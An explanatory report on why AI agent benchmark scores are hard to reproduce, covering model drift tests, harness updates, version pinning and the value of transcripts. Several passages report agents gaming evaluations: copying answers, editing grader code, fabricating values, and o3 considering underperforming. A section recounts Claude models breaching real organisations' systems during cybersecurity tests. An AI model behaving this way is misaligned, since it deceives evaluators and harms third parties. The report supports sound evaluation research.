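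### Why a small change matters more over many steps

Suppose a task takes 50 independent steps, all of which have to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p⁵⁰. That is 60.5% when p = 0.99 and 36.4% when p = 0.98.

A one-point change per step is hard to see in a short test. On 198 questions, the difference between 99% and 98% is two questions. The sample-size formula used earlier gives about 2,300 single-step trials per version to detect it with 80% power, compared with about 64 complete runs per version to detect the fall from 60.5% to 36.4%. (Those 64 runs contain up to 3,200 steps, so they aren't necessarily cheaper.)

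In practice, an agent's steps aren't independent. An agent that runs its tests can notice a mistake and fix it, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. Faults can also cluster. At Anthropic, a conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. If each request had gone to a random server instead, a 0.8% chance of misrouting would have affected about a third of all 50-request runs at least once. Clustering would have left more runs untouched and done more damage to the affected ones, so a small evaluation could easily have missed the fault or been badly distorted by it.

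### How an outsider can test an endpoint

An outsider who saved some replies at the time of the original evaluation can test whether the endpoint now behaves differently:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and settings, send each prompt many times, and save the replies as a reference.
2. Later, send the same prompts again with the same settings.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of replies, such as the difference in how often a particular answer appears.
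4. Mix the old and new replies to each prompt, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance again. Repeat this B times.
5. Count the number of shuffles, b, in which the distance is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1).

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the real distance should be similar to the distances obtained by shuffling the labels. A small p-value means that few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one.

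Suppose a model answers "yes" to a borderline question in 9 of 10 old replies and 3 of 10 new ones. The distance is 0.6. With only 20 replies, a computer can check all 184,756 ways of dividing them into two groups of ten. Only 3,652 of these give a distance of 0.6 or more, so the p-value is about 0.02.

Replies can vary with server load, so a reference sample collected in one quiet hour could make a busy afternoon look like a new model. It's safer to spread both samples over several days and times of day. A daily test at the 5% level would also give about 18 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. A large p-value doesn't show that the endpoint is the same, because the sample may be too small to reveal a change.

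A real change may not affect a model's ability. For instance, a sensitive test might pick up the two extra newlines that OpenAI found in Codex requests. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and found that the share of its code answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun wrapping its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running unedited. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this was a change in format and gave little evidence about coding ability. They also pointed out that the study's original maths test asked whether numbers were prime but used only primes, so a model that switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would seem to have lost the skill.

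### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

More recent methods differ mainly in what they need from the provider. *You've Changed* (2025) needs only ordinary text. It compares the linguistic features of text collected at different times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. It could also detect subtle prompt injections (instructions inserted into the model's input) and changes in the mix of text from different models. Detecting a changed mix could help when a provider sends only part of its traffic to a different model.

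Token probabilities contain much more information than text. Suppose an update raises the probability of one token from 50% to 52%. By the same sample-size formula, detecting this by counting replies would take about 9,800 replies before the update and 9,800 after. If the provider also returns log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned), the shift is visible almost directly, apart from rounding noise. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that can detect even a single fine-tuning step this way and costs far less to run than the two methods the paper compares it with. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

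B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, works without them. It searches for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, and tracks how often each token appears. At a low temperature, an update that opens a tiny gap between the two tokens' raw scores can greatly change how often each appears. If the gap is g, the model chooses the higher-scoring token over the other with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)) at temperature T. A gap of 0.02 gives 50.5% at temperature 1 but 88% at temperature 0.01.

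On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to models, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. The researchers controlled those models, so the results may not carry over fully to commercial endpoints. Newer Claude models also don't let customers lower the temperature, so customers can't make the test more sensitive that way.

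### Recording what the provider reports

All of these tests need reference replies, which evaluators can't collect after the endpoint has changed. They can make later checks easier by saving these replies during the original evaluation, along with the date, platform, API version and every setting they sent. OpenAI's API can also return a model's scheduled shutdown date, which an evaluator could publish beside the score.

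*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a framework for agent experiments. TRACE records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. If they differ, the reported name may identify the snapshot behind an alias or show that the provider substituted another model, but the serving system could still have changed even if the names match.

TRACE can also run the conditions of an experiment in random order. Suppose a researcher tests one set of instructions on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the provider changes the model overnight. The change would look like an effect of the instructions. If the researcher instead mixes the runs of both sets across the two days, the model change adds noise to both but is much less likely to favour one.

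Recording the time of each run helps with faults that providers announce. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation on 27 October covering three of the company's API services. The first notice gave no cause, and "degraded performance" could mean slow or failed requests as well as worse answers. An evaluator who had recorded run times could find the runs from that period and repeat them while the model was still available.

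## What changes when the agent's software is updated?

An agent can change even if its model stays the same, because developers keep updating the harness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares et al., 2026) counted 494 stable releases of Claude Code between February 2025 and late August 2026, or about six a week. A score labelled "Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5" could therefore come from any of dozens of agent versions. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses can change a coding score by up to 15%, and some updates change the harness so much that they amount to a switch.

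### What the harness controls

An update to the harness can change any of the following:

- Instructions, which cover things like how to edit code and when to ask permission. The developers of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, revised theirs because the agent sometimes made changes when the user had only asked a question.
- Tool definitions, whose descriptions can contain instructions too. One Claude Code tool has a description of 19,290 characters, which is longer than all the instructions outside the tool definitions.
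- Trimming of context. The harness resends the conversation at every turn and has to shorten it when it gets too long. According to Anthropic's list of settings, Claude Code passes on at most 30,000 characters of a command's output by default, so the model may never see an error buried in a long test log. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 was also in this part of the harness. It could delete the model's reasoning from the turn still in progress.
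- Time limits and retries. Claude Code stops a command after two minutes by default, though the model can ask for up to ten. A test suite that takes three minutes could finish under one release and time out under another. The harness also determines whether a failed request to the model gets a second try or ends the run.
- Stopping rules, such as the maximum number of steps.

### The first request from 1,886 releases

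Paixão and colleagues call the instructions and tool definitions together the "instruction stack". They intercepted the agents' requests to find out what the stack contains, because reading the source code isn't reliable. Claude Code's source is closed, and the open-source agents assemble their requests from several places while running.

The researchers tried to run all 1,911 stable releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode published before 25 August 2026. For each one, a script installed the release in a fresh container with an empty working folder, redirected its requests to a local server and submitted the prompt "I AM THE USER PROMPT". The server saved the first request intended for the main model. Some agents first call a helper model to generate a session title, so the researchers filtered out those requests. The process worked for 1,886 releases.

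The last Claude Code release in the study, 2.1.243, sent a request of 74,078 characters. The user's prompt made up 21 of them and the definitions of 20 tools made up 57,346. The system prompt was 13% of the request, so publishing it alone would leave out most of what the model received.

To measure how often the stack changes, the researchers divided the instructions into segments of about a sentence and compared each release with the one before it, masking values that vary for other reasons, such as the date and the version number. At least one segment or tool changed in 544 of 1,867 comparisons (29%). If changes were evenly spread, the stack would stay the same through ten updates in a row only about 3% of the time (0.71¹⁰). Changes come in bursts, so the real figure is probably higher.

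Most changes were small. The median edit affected between 0.6% and 2.0% of the request, depending on the agent. But in each agent, five to ten updates accounted for half of the characters edited. Version numbers don't reliably show which updates are large. Qwen Code 0.21.2 looks like a minor patch, but it added 65,282 characters of tool definitions.

Some edits to the agent's instructions would affect what a researcher measures. Many Claude Code releases up to 1.0.128 included an instruction not to add comments to code unless asked. From 2.1.154, the instruction was to match the amount of commenting in the existing code. Someone comparing code from the two periods might mistake the effect of this edit for a change in the model.

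The study captured only the first request, in an empty folder with default settings, so it missed anything the agents load later. It also didn't run any tasks, so it can't show which edits changed behaviour. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The instruction that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026 for hurting coding quality was about 130 characters long, less than 0.2% of the length of version 2.1.243's request.

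### Claude Code 2.1.69 and 2.1.70

On 5 March 2026, Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool, ToolSearch. The captured request shrank from 77,601 to 20,380 characters. The definitions returned a day later in 2.1.70.

With tool search, the model starts with a summary of the available tools and has to look up a tool before using it. According to Anthropic's documentation, each search loads up to five tools by default. This leaves more room in the context window for the task, and models choose tools less accurately when more than 30 to 50 are loaded at once. But each search takes an extra exchange with the model, so the agent can take different steps on the same task even if the model and the user's prompt haven't changed.

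Anthropic's release notes suggest why tool search disappeared from the researchers' requests after a day. Version 2.1.70 began to detect when a user had redirected requests to a third-party gateway, and it turned tool search off in those cases because it had been causing errors. The researchers had redirected requests to their own server, which Claude Code may well have treated as a gateway. If so, the long request came back because of the researchers' setup, and customers who connected directly to Anthropic kept the short one.

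Tool search stayed off by default behind gateways until version 2.1.304, later than any release in the study. The 74,078-character request from 2.1.243 may therefore also be longer than the requests most users' copies sent. Paixão and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and their data can't confirm it or rule it out. Running 2.1.70 with tool search forced on wouldn't help, because that setting didn't work behind a gateway until 2.1.72.

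The notes for 2.1.70 also describe a fix for empty replies right after a tool search. The way the server presented the tool definitions could cause a model to stop early. An evaluator using 2.1.69 could have counted such runs as failures of the model.

Version 2.1.69 moved the tool definitions behind a search, but Anthropic's release notes, which list about 100 changes, don't mention it. According to the notes, the update also moved some subscribers from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, so updating the harness could change the model as well.

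### Thirty-five releases with one fixed model

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how harness updates affect an agent's performance. They ran one open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that no provider could change it. They tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, skipping 0.0.11 because a bug had severely restricted its tools. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a ten-minute limit per run, for a total of 3,500 runs.

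The releases solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with a range from 23% to 39%. The share solved showed no significant trend across releases (rank correlation with release order = 0.21, p = 0.23). Token use clearly increased, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, a rise of 71%.

The researchers offer two reasons for the rise. The first request grew by about 8%, and the number of turns grew by 18%. These compound because the harness resends the conversation every turn. If the first request has b tokens and each turn adds another a, the total input over n turns is:

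nb + an(n − 1)/2

An 8% increase in b and an 18% increase in turns raise the first term by 27% and the second by about 40%. The total therefore grows by at most about 40%, well short of 71%. Something else probably increased too, such as the length of the tool results or the number of very long runs.

An update can greatly change how an agent works without changing its success rate. Qwen Code 0.1.5 came out one day after 0.1.4, with rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. Both releases solved 26.0% of the tasks, but the average number of tool calls rose from 7.3 to 10.6, and token use rose by 52%, from 216,600 to 329,900 per task. The benchmark tests only the final code, not how many files the agent read to produce it.

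The score also treats all failures alike, giving zero whether the agent submits a wrong fix or none at all. A wrong fix is worse for the user, who has to discover that it's wrong. The agent submitted a fix for 52% to 94% of the tasks, depending on the release.

The paper's figures for individual releases need some caution because they are inconsistent. For example, it gives the increase in tokens at 0.1.5 as 52% in one section and 139% in another. The researchers released their raw results, so readers can check these figures without running the agent again.

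### What 50 tasks can and can't detect

When the same setup was run twice, a task had the same outcome, solved or unsolved, 87.7% of the time. Ben Sghaier and colleagues take this to confirm that the differences between releases came from the harness. But about six of the 50 tasks still changed outcome from one run to the next, which is enough to obscure the differences in most comparisons.

We can estimate the noise from the agreement rate. If a task has probability p of being solved, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This averages 0.123 across the tasks, so p(1 − p) averages 0.0615. The solve rate for one sweep of 50 tasks therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.0615/50), or 3.5 percentage points. Averaging two sweeps per release reduces this to 2.5 points, and the difference between two releases has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. To be detected with 80% power, a difference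 must be about 2.8 times that standard deviation, which is ten points, or five tasks out of 50.

No single update in the study clearly meets that threshold. The paper describes the update from 0.5.0 to 0.5.1 as the largest improvement, from 27% to 34%, and suggests that a five-line change to the default sampling settings may have helped. A seven-point change is two standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one or two changes that large among 34 updates. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 32.5% for 0.5.0, which would make the improvement less than two points.

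The 35 releases together are more informative. If they were all equally good, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about ten points by chance. They actually differed by 16, so some releases probably were better than others, though the study can't reliably identify which. A steady improvement is easier to detect than a single jump because all 35 scores contribute to the estimate. Even so, an 80% chance of detecting it would require a total improvement of about four points across the series, and more if the releases also differ in other ways. A finding of "no significant trend" therefore doesn't rule out a small improvement.

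Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. If an update makes an agent delete a user's files in 1% of runs, there's a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 independent runs won't include a single case.

The sample also has few long tasks, where changes to context trimming would probably matter most. Only five of the 50 tasks were estimated to take a human more than an hour to fix, and none more than four hours. The study covers only one model and one harness, and a stronger model might handle a longer set of instructions better.

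### Automatic updates and version pinning

Pinning a harness means installing a chosen version and preventing it from updating. According to Anthropic's setup guide, Claude Code, when installed with its standard installer, downloads updates in the background and switches to the new version the next time it starts. Without pinning, an evaluation that restarts the program for each of 500 tasks could begin on one version and finish on another.

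Two people who install Claude Code on the same day may get different versions. The default channel provides each release immediately, while the "stable" channel is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. An evaluator can avoid this by installing a specific version. Setting DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER then stops background updates but still allows manual ones, while DISABLE_UPDATES blocks both. Anthropic also publishes a checksum for each release, so an outsider can confirm that they have exactly the same program.

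Old harness releases are much easier to recover than retired models. Paixão and colleagues got 493 of the 494 Claude Code releases to send a request, including releases from early 2025. They used a local server in place of the model, so this shows only that the programs still start. The model that an old release calls may no longer exist. A newly launched model can also require a more recent Claude Code than the stable channel offers, so an evaluator who wants to change only the model may have to change the harness as well.

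Pinning a version keeps the program's code the same, but the program may still load settings from a server. Developers often use feature flags, switches they can change remotely without publishing a release. Claude Code saves its flag values on disk, and version 2.1.70 fixed a bug that had kept some of them from refreshing. Two computers running the same earlier version could therefore have had different flag values. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the open-source agents and found that a flag can determine whether a piece of text reaches the model.

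Several other parts can vary under a fixed version of Claude Code:

- Organisations can deliver settings to their users' copies from a server.
- In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions, the review can take place on Anthropic's server. If the classifier there changes, the agent may be blocked from doing something it could do the week before.
- Short model names such as "opus" are aliases.
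- The same version can send different requests to different platforms. Microsoft's Azure-hosted service rejects tool search, for example, so Claude Code loads all the tool definitions at the start there.

An evaluator can catch some of these differences by saving and comparing the first request of each run. Paixão and colleagues recommend archiving the captured stack with the agent release and the capture conditions. Logging the requests without redirecting them is safer, since redirection may have brought back the tool definitions in 2.1.70. The log won't include a review that happens on the provider's server.

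## What can readers not check without the transcripts?

Paixão and colleagues recommend archiving an agent's first request, which preserves what the agent received but not what it did next. A published score doesn't record the agent's actions either, because the grader reduces each run to a pass or a fail. A run can involve thousands of actions, and these may differ greatly between two runs with the same grade.

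Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators need transcripts to tell whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, and whether the agent did anything unsafe during the test. They read hundreds of transcripts from public leaderboards and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test AI models, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

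### What a pass or fail leaves out

A score overstates ability when an agent gets the right answer in a way the designers didn't intend. Web-browsing agents have come across a benchmark's answers online and copied them. On SWE-bench, coding agents have looked up the real fix in the project's later history, which the test environment still contained. Other agents have edited the evaluation code so that it reported success.

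A score can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute found that some models had refused the tasks or quietly stopped trying. The grader marked these runs as failures, so readers of the score might have concluded that the models couldn't carry out the attacks.

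Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to how the agent will do elsewhere. On some cybersecurity tasks, performance kept rising as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million. An agent that ran out of tokens while making progress might succeed with a higher limit, but one that had been stuck for hours probably wouldn't, and the transcript shows which happened. Some checks of this kind need only the final code, such as whether project maintainers would accept a solution. METR found that they would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

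Whether a tight token limit makes a score wrong depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The score is too low if it's meant to measure hacking ability in general. If it's meant to measure one agent with that limit, it's correct, but it may not apply to a user who can use more tokens.

Readers also can't tell from the grade whether the agent did harm along the way. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a branch of the project. An agent can also pass after skipping a confirmation the rules required. In one test, OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on purpose before it answered honestly, and its answer alone would not have revealed this.

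To decide whether an agent cheated, a reader needs the full instructions, since they determine what counted as cheating. To decide whether cheating inflated the score, the reader also needs the result of each run. If nearly all the agents that cheated failed anyway, cheating hardly affected the score.

### Twenty-five faulty tasks out of 50

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-bench Airline. In each of its 50 tasks, the agent handles a request from a customer simulated by another language model. The agent has to look up and change bookings in a database while following the airline's written policy. The researchers tested 13 models with the same simple harness.

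The researchers began with tasks that had success rates below 5% and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. These tasks helped them write a rubric for telling an agent's mistakes from errors in the benchmark. Two language models then applied the rubric to failed runs, using the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 (success on all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

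The evidence that the 25 tasks were faulty is the specific error Kirgis and colleagues identified in each one. The increase in the average success rate, from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, isn't separate evidence. The faulty tasks must average 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0), and removing the half of any benchmark that agents almost never pass would nearly double the average. The researchers also used low success rates to help decide where to look for errors. A team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark by hand and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two teams broadly agree, but a corrected score would depend somewhat on whose list an evaluator used.

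Anyone could find some of these errors without transcripts by comparing the public answer key with the policy. But in at least three of the ambiguous tasks, the simulated customer strayed from the scenario during the conversation, for example by cancelling a booking instead of asking for a certificate. Readers couldn't have seen that from the task files alone.

The transcripts also showed how agents failed. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A language model judged how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks allow only a rough estimate, but this difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

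### Copied answers, wrong charges and a leaked test

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. They used a language model to search about a tenth of the transcripts (2,184, from four of the benchmarks) for behaviours such as cheating, ignoring instructions and misusing tools.

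On AssistantBench, which sets research tasks on the web, the researchers found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answer in a public copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. In two of the three cases they describe, the agent carried on without using the answer, but a list of the websites it visited would have made it look as if it had cheated. There may be more such cases in the runs they didn't analyse, including those on GAIA, another web benchmark that they also ran on a public test set.

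CORE-Bench requires agents to reproduce a paper's results by running its code, but some agents answered without running it. When a script kept giving errors, one agent edited the file and inserted made-up values.

Some low scores came from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench told agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find the information, while the harness told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents returned an explanation for abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer. To spot this conflict, readers need a transcript that includes both sets of instructions.

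The analysis also found expensive mistakes on τ-bench Airline. One agent refunded a customer $200 for a delay instead of the correct $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. The benchmark scores these runs no lower than a run in which the agent wrongly does nothing.

These mistakes all came from a harness with a serious bug. The harness, part of the official τ-bench code, showed the model worked examples before each task, and these included tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on evaluations with it before the log analysis revealed the leak, and they discarded all of its scores. The mistakes therefore illustrate what agents can do, but they aren't a reliable guide to how often agents make such mistakes.

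Even a complete transcript can't show whether a failed run would have succeeded under different conditions. Agents ran into a barrier, such as a crashing browser or a missing package, in 40% of failed runs on CORE-Bench and 56% on AssistantBench. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't tell whether those agents would have succeeded without the barrier or failed later for another reason. To find out, they would have had to restore the agent and its environment to the moment of the error, fix the error and continue the run, which requires a working copy of the agent as well as the transcript.

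### Are transcripts worth the trouble?

Kirgis and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that the solution to a faulty benchmark is a better benchmark. They agree in principle, but they expect agents to keep finding shortcuts that no designer foresaw. This is a good answer about shortcuts, but it's less convincing for errors like a wrong date of birth in an answer key, which careful checking could have caught before release. Even so, a better benchmark doesn't correct the scores already published on the old one.

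A reader who sees only the outcome can't tell whether an agent took a shortcut that would fail outside the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues argue that judging agents by outcomes alone confuses a test with real use, because a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. Whether a shortcut matters therefore depends on whether it would work elsewhere. A customer with a broken program may not mind if the agent copies a fix from another project. But an agent that copies answers from a benchmark's dataset can't do the same for a question that isn't in the dataset.

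Supporters of this view would test for safety separately. Separate tests make sense for known risks, but they would miss unexpected harm that an agent causes during an ordinary test of ability.

The last objection is that reading transcripts at scale is expensive and relies on language models that make mistakes of their own. Kirgis and colleagues think that looking for a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. People still need to check its judgements, though. In their study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the airline tasks as faulty, but the researchers agreed about only 23, so relying on it alone would have meant throwing out 12 sound tasks. This is a reason to release the transcripts along with the judge's conclusions, so that others can check them.

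They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. They give no figures, and this can't be true for every question. Reading can reveal a broken task, but reducing the random variation in a score takes more runs.

### When 62% becomes 55%

The company in the earlier example announced that its coding agent had fixed 310 of 500 bugs, or 62%. Suppose another team tests an agent with the same name a year later, and it fixes 275, or 55%.

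Chance alone probably doesn't explain the seven-point gap. The median standard deviation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* is 1.5 points. At that level, the difference between two single sweeps has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the gap is more than three standard deviations. Even if the agent had the same chance of solving every task, which would maximize the variation at these scores, the gap would be 2.3 standard deviations.

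The table lists the main candidates, assuming that the later team has full transcripts of its own runs and wants to know what the company's transcripts would add.

| Possible cause | What the original transcripts would show | Would they settle the question? |
|---|---|---|
| The teams counted crashed runs differently | Which runs crashed | Yes, after re-scoring both sets under one rule |
| The grader changed | The final code from each run | Yes, after grading both sets the same way |
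| The old agent used a shortcut that no longer works | The agent finding or copying the answer | Mostly, if they include the tool results |
| The later agent hit more time limits, refusals or failed requests | How often these happened before | Partly, since the affected runs might have failed anyway |
| The harness's instructions or tools changed | The old instructions and tool definitions | Partly, since they show the change but not its effect |
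| The provider changed the model or how it serves it | Perhaps a difference in the replies | Usually not, unless a fault left clear signs such as garbled text |
| Chance | One result for each task | No, because measuring variation takes repeated runs |

Suppose the original transcripts show that the agent copied 35 of its 310 fixes from the projects' later history, which the benchmark's maintainers have since removed. Subtracting those 35 leaves 275, the same as the later team's result. The shortcut still may not explain the whole drop, because the agent might have solved some of the 35 bugs without copying, in which case something else also lowered the later score. But without the transcripts, the later team might never have considered the shortcut and might have blamed the provider for making the model worse.

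Changes to the model are harder to identify because a transcript typically records the model's name, not its weights. When DeepSeek updated its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI switched to the new version the same day and kept the old endpoint name. Kapoor and colleagues also found that OpenRouter, by default, could send one request to a provider running a model with 4-bit numbers and the next to one using 8-bit numbers. Transcripts would differ after such a change, but they also differ between runs of an unchanged model, so a difference alone doesn't show that the model changed.

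A transcript can also omit a failure that the harness didn't record. Kapoor and colleagues warn that some agents fail silently when they reach a provider's rate limit, and the evaluation counts the failure as a wrong answer.

Version drift and missing transcripts cause more trouble together than either does alone. If the company keeps its transcripts private but the old agent version still works, the later team can produce new ones. These won't record the same runs, but a shortcut that the agent used on 35 of 500 tasks would almost certainly appear again if the test environment hasn't changed. If the old version is gone but the transcripts are public, the team can look for the shortcut in them.

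If the old version is gone and the transcripts are private, the later team can neither rerun the original evaluation nor read what the agent did. Only the company can investigate, and only if it kept the records. If it deleted them, nobody can recreate them.

### Incidents found in stored runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

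The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic hadn't noticed any of them before the review, and neither had the two affected organisations it reached. The tests measured whether a model could retrieve hidden information, so a score wouldn't have revealed what else the model did. Anthropic generally stores the transcripts of its benchmark evaluations, and identified all three incidents by the day after the review began.

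Rerunning the evaluations would have been a poor substitute for the transcripts. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so 1,000 new runs at that rate would have only a 4% chance of including at least one case. Once someone had corrected the configuration, new runs couldn't have reached the real systems.

Anthropic had kept the records, but its first search was incomplete. In September, it reported that its July scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It found them in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

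Anthropic also revised its explanation based on the stored transcripts. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had given those statements too much weight. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

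Anthropic got some of its evidence by restarting the models at chosen points in the saved transcripts, sometimes after editing what the models had seen. In one incident, the model had stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted that model from the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. This experiment required both the transcript and the model, because the transcript alone would have shown only that the model stopped.

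## Why are transcripts withheld, and can they be shared safely?

Developers have some good reasons for keeping transcripts private. But most of their reasons apply to only part of a transcript, such as the web pages an agent retrieved or the model's hidden reasoning, so they rarely justify withholding all of it.

### Test answers and dangerous instructions

Transcripts posted online may end up in a developer's training data, and a later model could then score well by remembering the answers. They can reveal the task text, the grader's output and any successful solution. This is a strong reason to withhold transcripts if the tasks are secret, because an agent refers to its task throughout a run and removing every trace would be hard. If the tasks and answers are already public, a transcript adds only a worked solution.

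*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that contamination is a manageable risk, and less harmful than relying on scores nobody can check. Results for individual questions can also help reveal contamination. To show that such releases are feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Their proposal includes releasing the questions, which would make a secret test public, so it suits public benchmarks better.

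Some transcripts are dangerous to publish because they contain working instructions for an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how well AI systems resist jailbreaks. Its developers treat every disclosure as irreversible and judge it by the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm. They publish an overall grade for each system, but withhold its scores for particular hazards and types of attack, reporting those only as figures pooled across systems. Readers can learn which attacks tend to work, but not which one works best on a given product.

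*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of whether models disclose hazardous biomedical information, has a public release and a restricted one. The public release includes the grading rubric, the evaluation code, redacted prompt templates and some sample responses, with placeholders for restricted entities and procedural details. This shows how the test works, but readers can't properly regrade a response without the details that determined its grade.

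The best reason to withhold a whole transcript is that publishing it could be dangerous. This applies only to dangerous tasks, so it doesn't justify withholding a transcript in which an agent rebooks a flight.

### Private records and copyrighted pages

Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, tested an agent that gathers evidence of what medical researchers' work has achieved. They ran it on ten researchers funded through a programme at their own university. They released the code, prompts and configuration, but the programme's internal grant records remain private, so they describe the analysis as "not reproducible by others".

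Readers can still check some of the arithmetic, though not whether the findings were true. Two staff members reviewed 507 findings. Both kept 414 (81.7%), both rejected 31, and they disagreed on 62, so they agreed on 87.8%. If the disagreements split evenly, each reviewer rejected 62 findings in total, and chance alone would produce 78.5% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then (0.878 − 0.785) / (1 − 0.785), or 0.43, the same as the published figure.

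Removing the ten researchers' names probably wouldn't protect them, because readers could still identify them from their careers and grants. The team's choice to withhold nearly everything is reasonable, though it could publish transcripts for a few volunteers. Benchmarks with invented customers, such as τ-bench, don't have this privacy problem.

Copyright covers much less of a transcript. For *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,644 trajectories from 18 models to compare how agents go about everyday tasks. They plan to release the trajectories but include only the web addresses of search results, because the retrieved text may be under copyright.

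This has little effect on their study, since most of the behaviours they track, such as whether an agent asks a clarifying question, appear in its messages and tool calls. It would matter more to someone checking whether an agent had reported its sources accurately. A reader can follow the links, but the pages may have changed or disappeared.

### Trade secrets and hidden reasoning

A transcript can reveal a company's instructions to the model, its tool definitions and how its harness trims context. Companies can't easily keep the instructions and tool definitions secret anyway in software that customers install, as Paixão and colleagues showed by capturing those used by Claude Code.

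The model's hidden reasoning is more sensitive, partly because a competitor could use it to train a model of its own. In an account of its security practices, METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four categories:

1. Published results and transcripts.
2. Unpublished results and transcripts from public models.
3. Outputs from private models, or outputs that include hidden reasoning.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as details of a model's architecture and training.

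Ordinary transcripts from public models are therefore less sensitive than those with hidden reasoning. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR also removed some longer extracts of reasoning from its report on GPT-5, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

Without the hidden reasoning, readers can still see whether an agent copied an answer or deleted a file, but they may not be able to tell whether it considered underperforming on purpose.

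### Size, and no stated reason

Text transcripts take up little storage space. At roughly four bytes per token, 500 runs as long as those of the latest Qwen Code releases (about 668,000 tokens each) take up about 1.3 gigabytes, even if the file includes every copy of the conversation that the harness resent. Screenshots and copies of the test environment can take up far more space, but evaluators can leave them out.

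Checking transcripts before release takes more time. At five minutes each, one person would need about 42 hours to check 500 transcripts. Software can do a first pass, though it may miss things.

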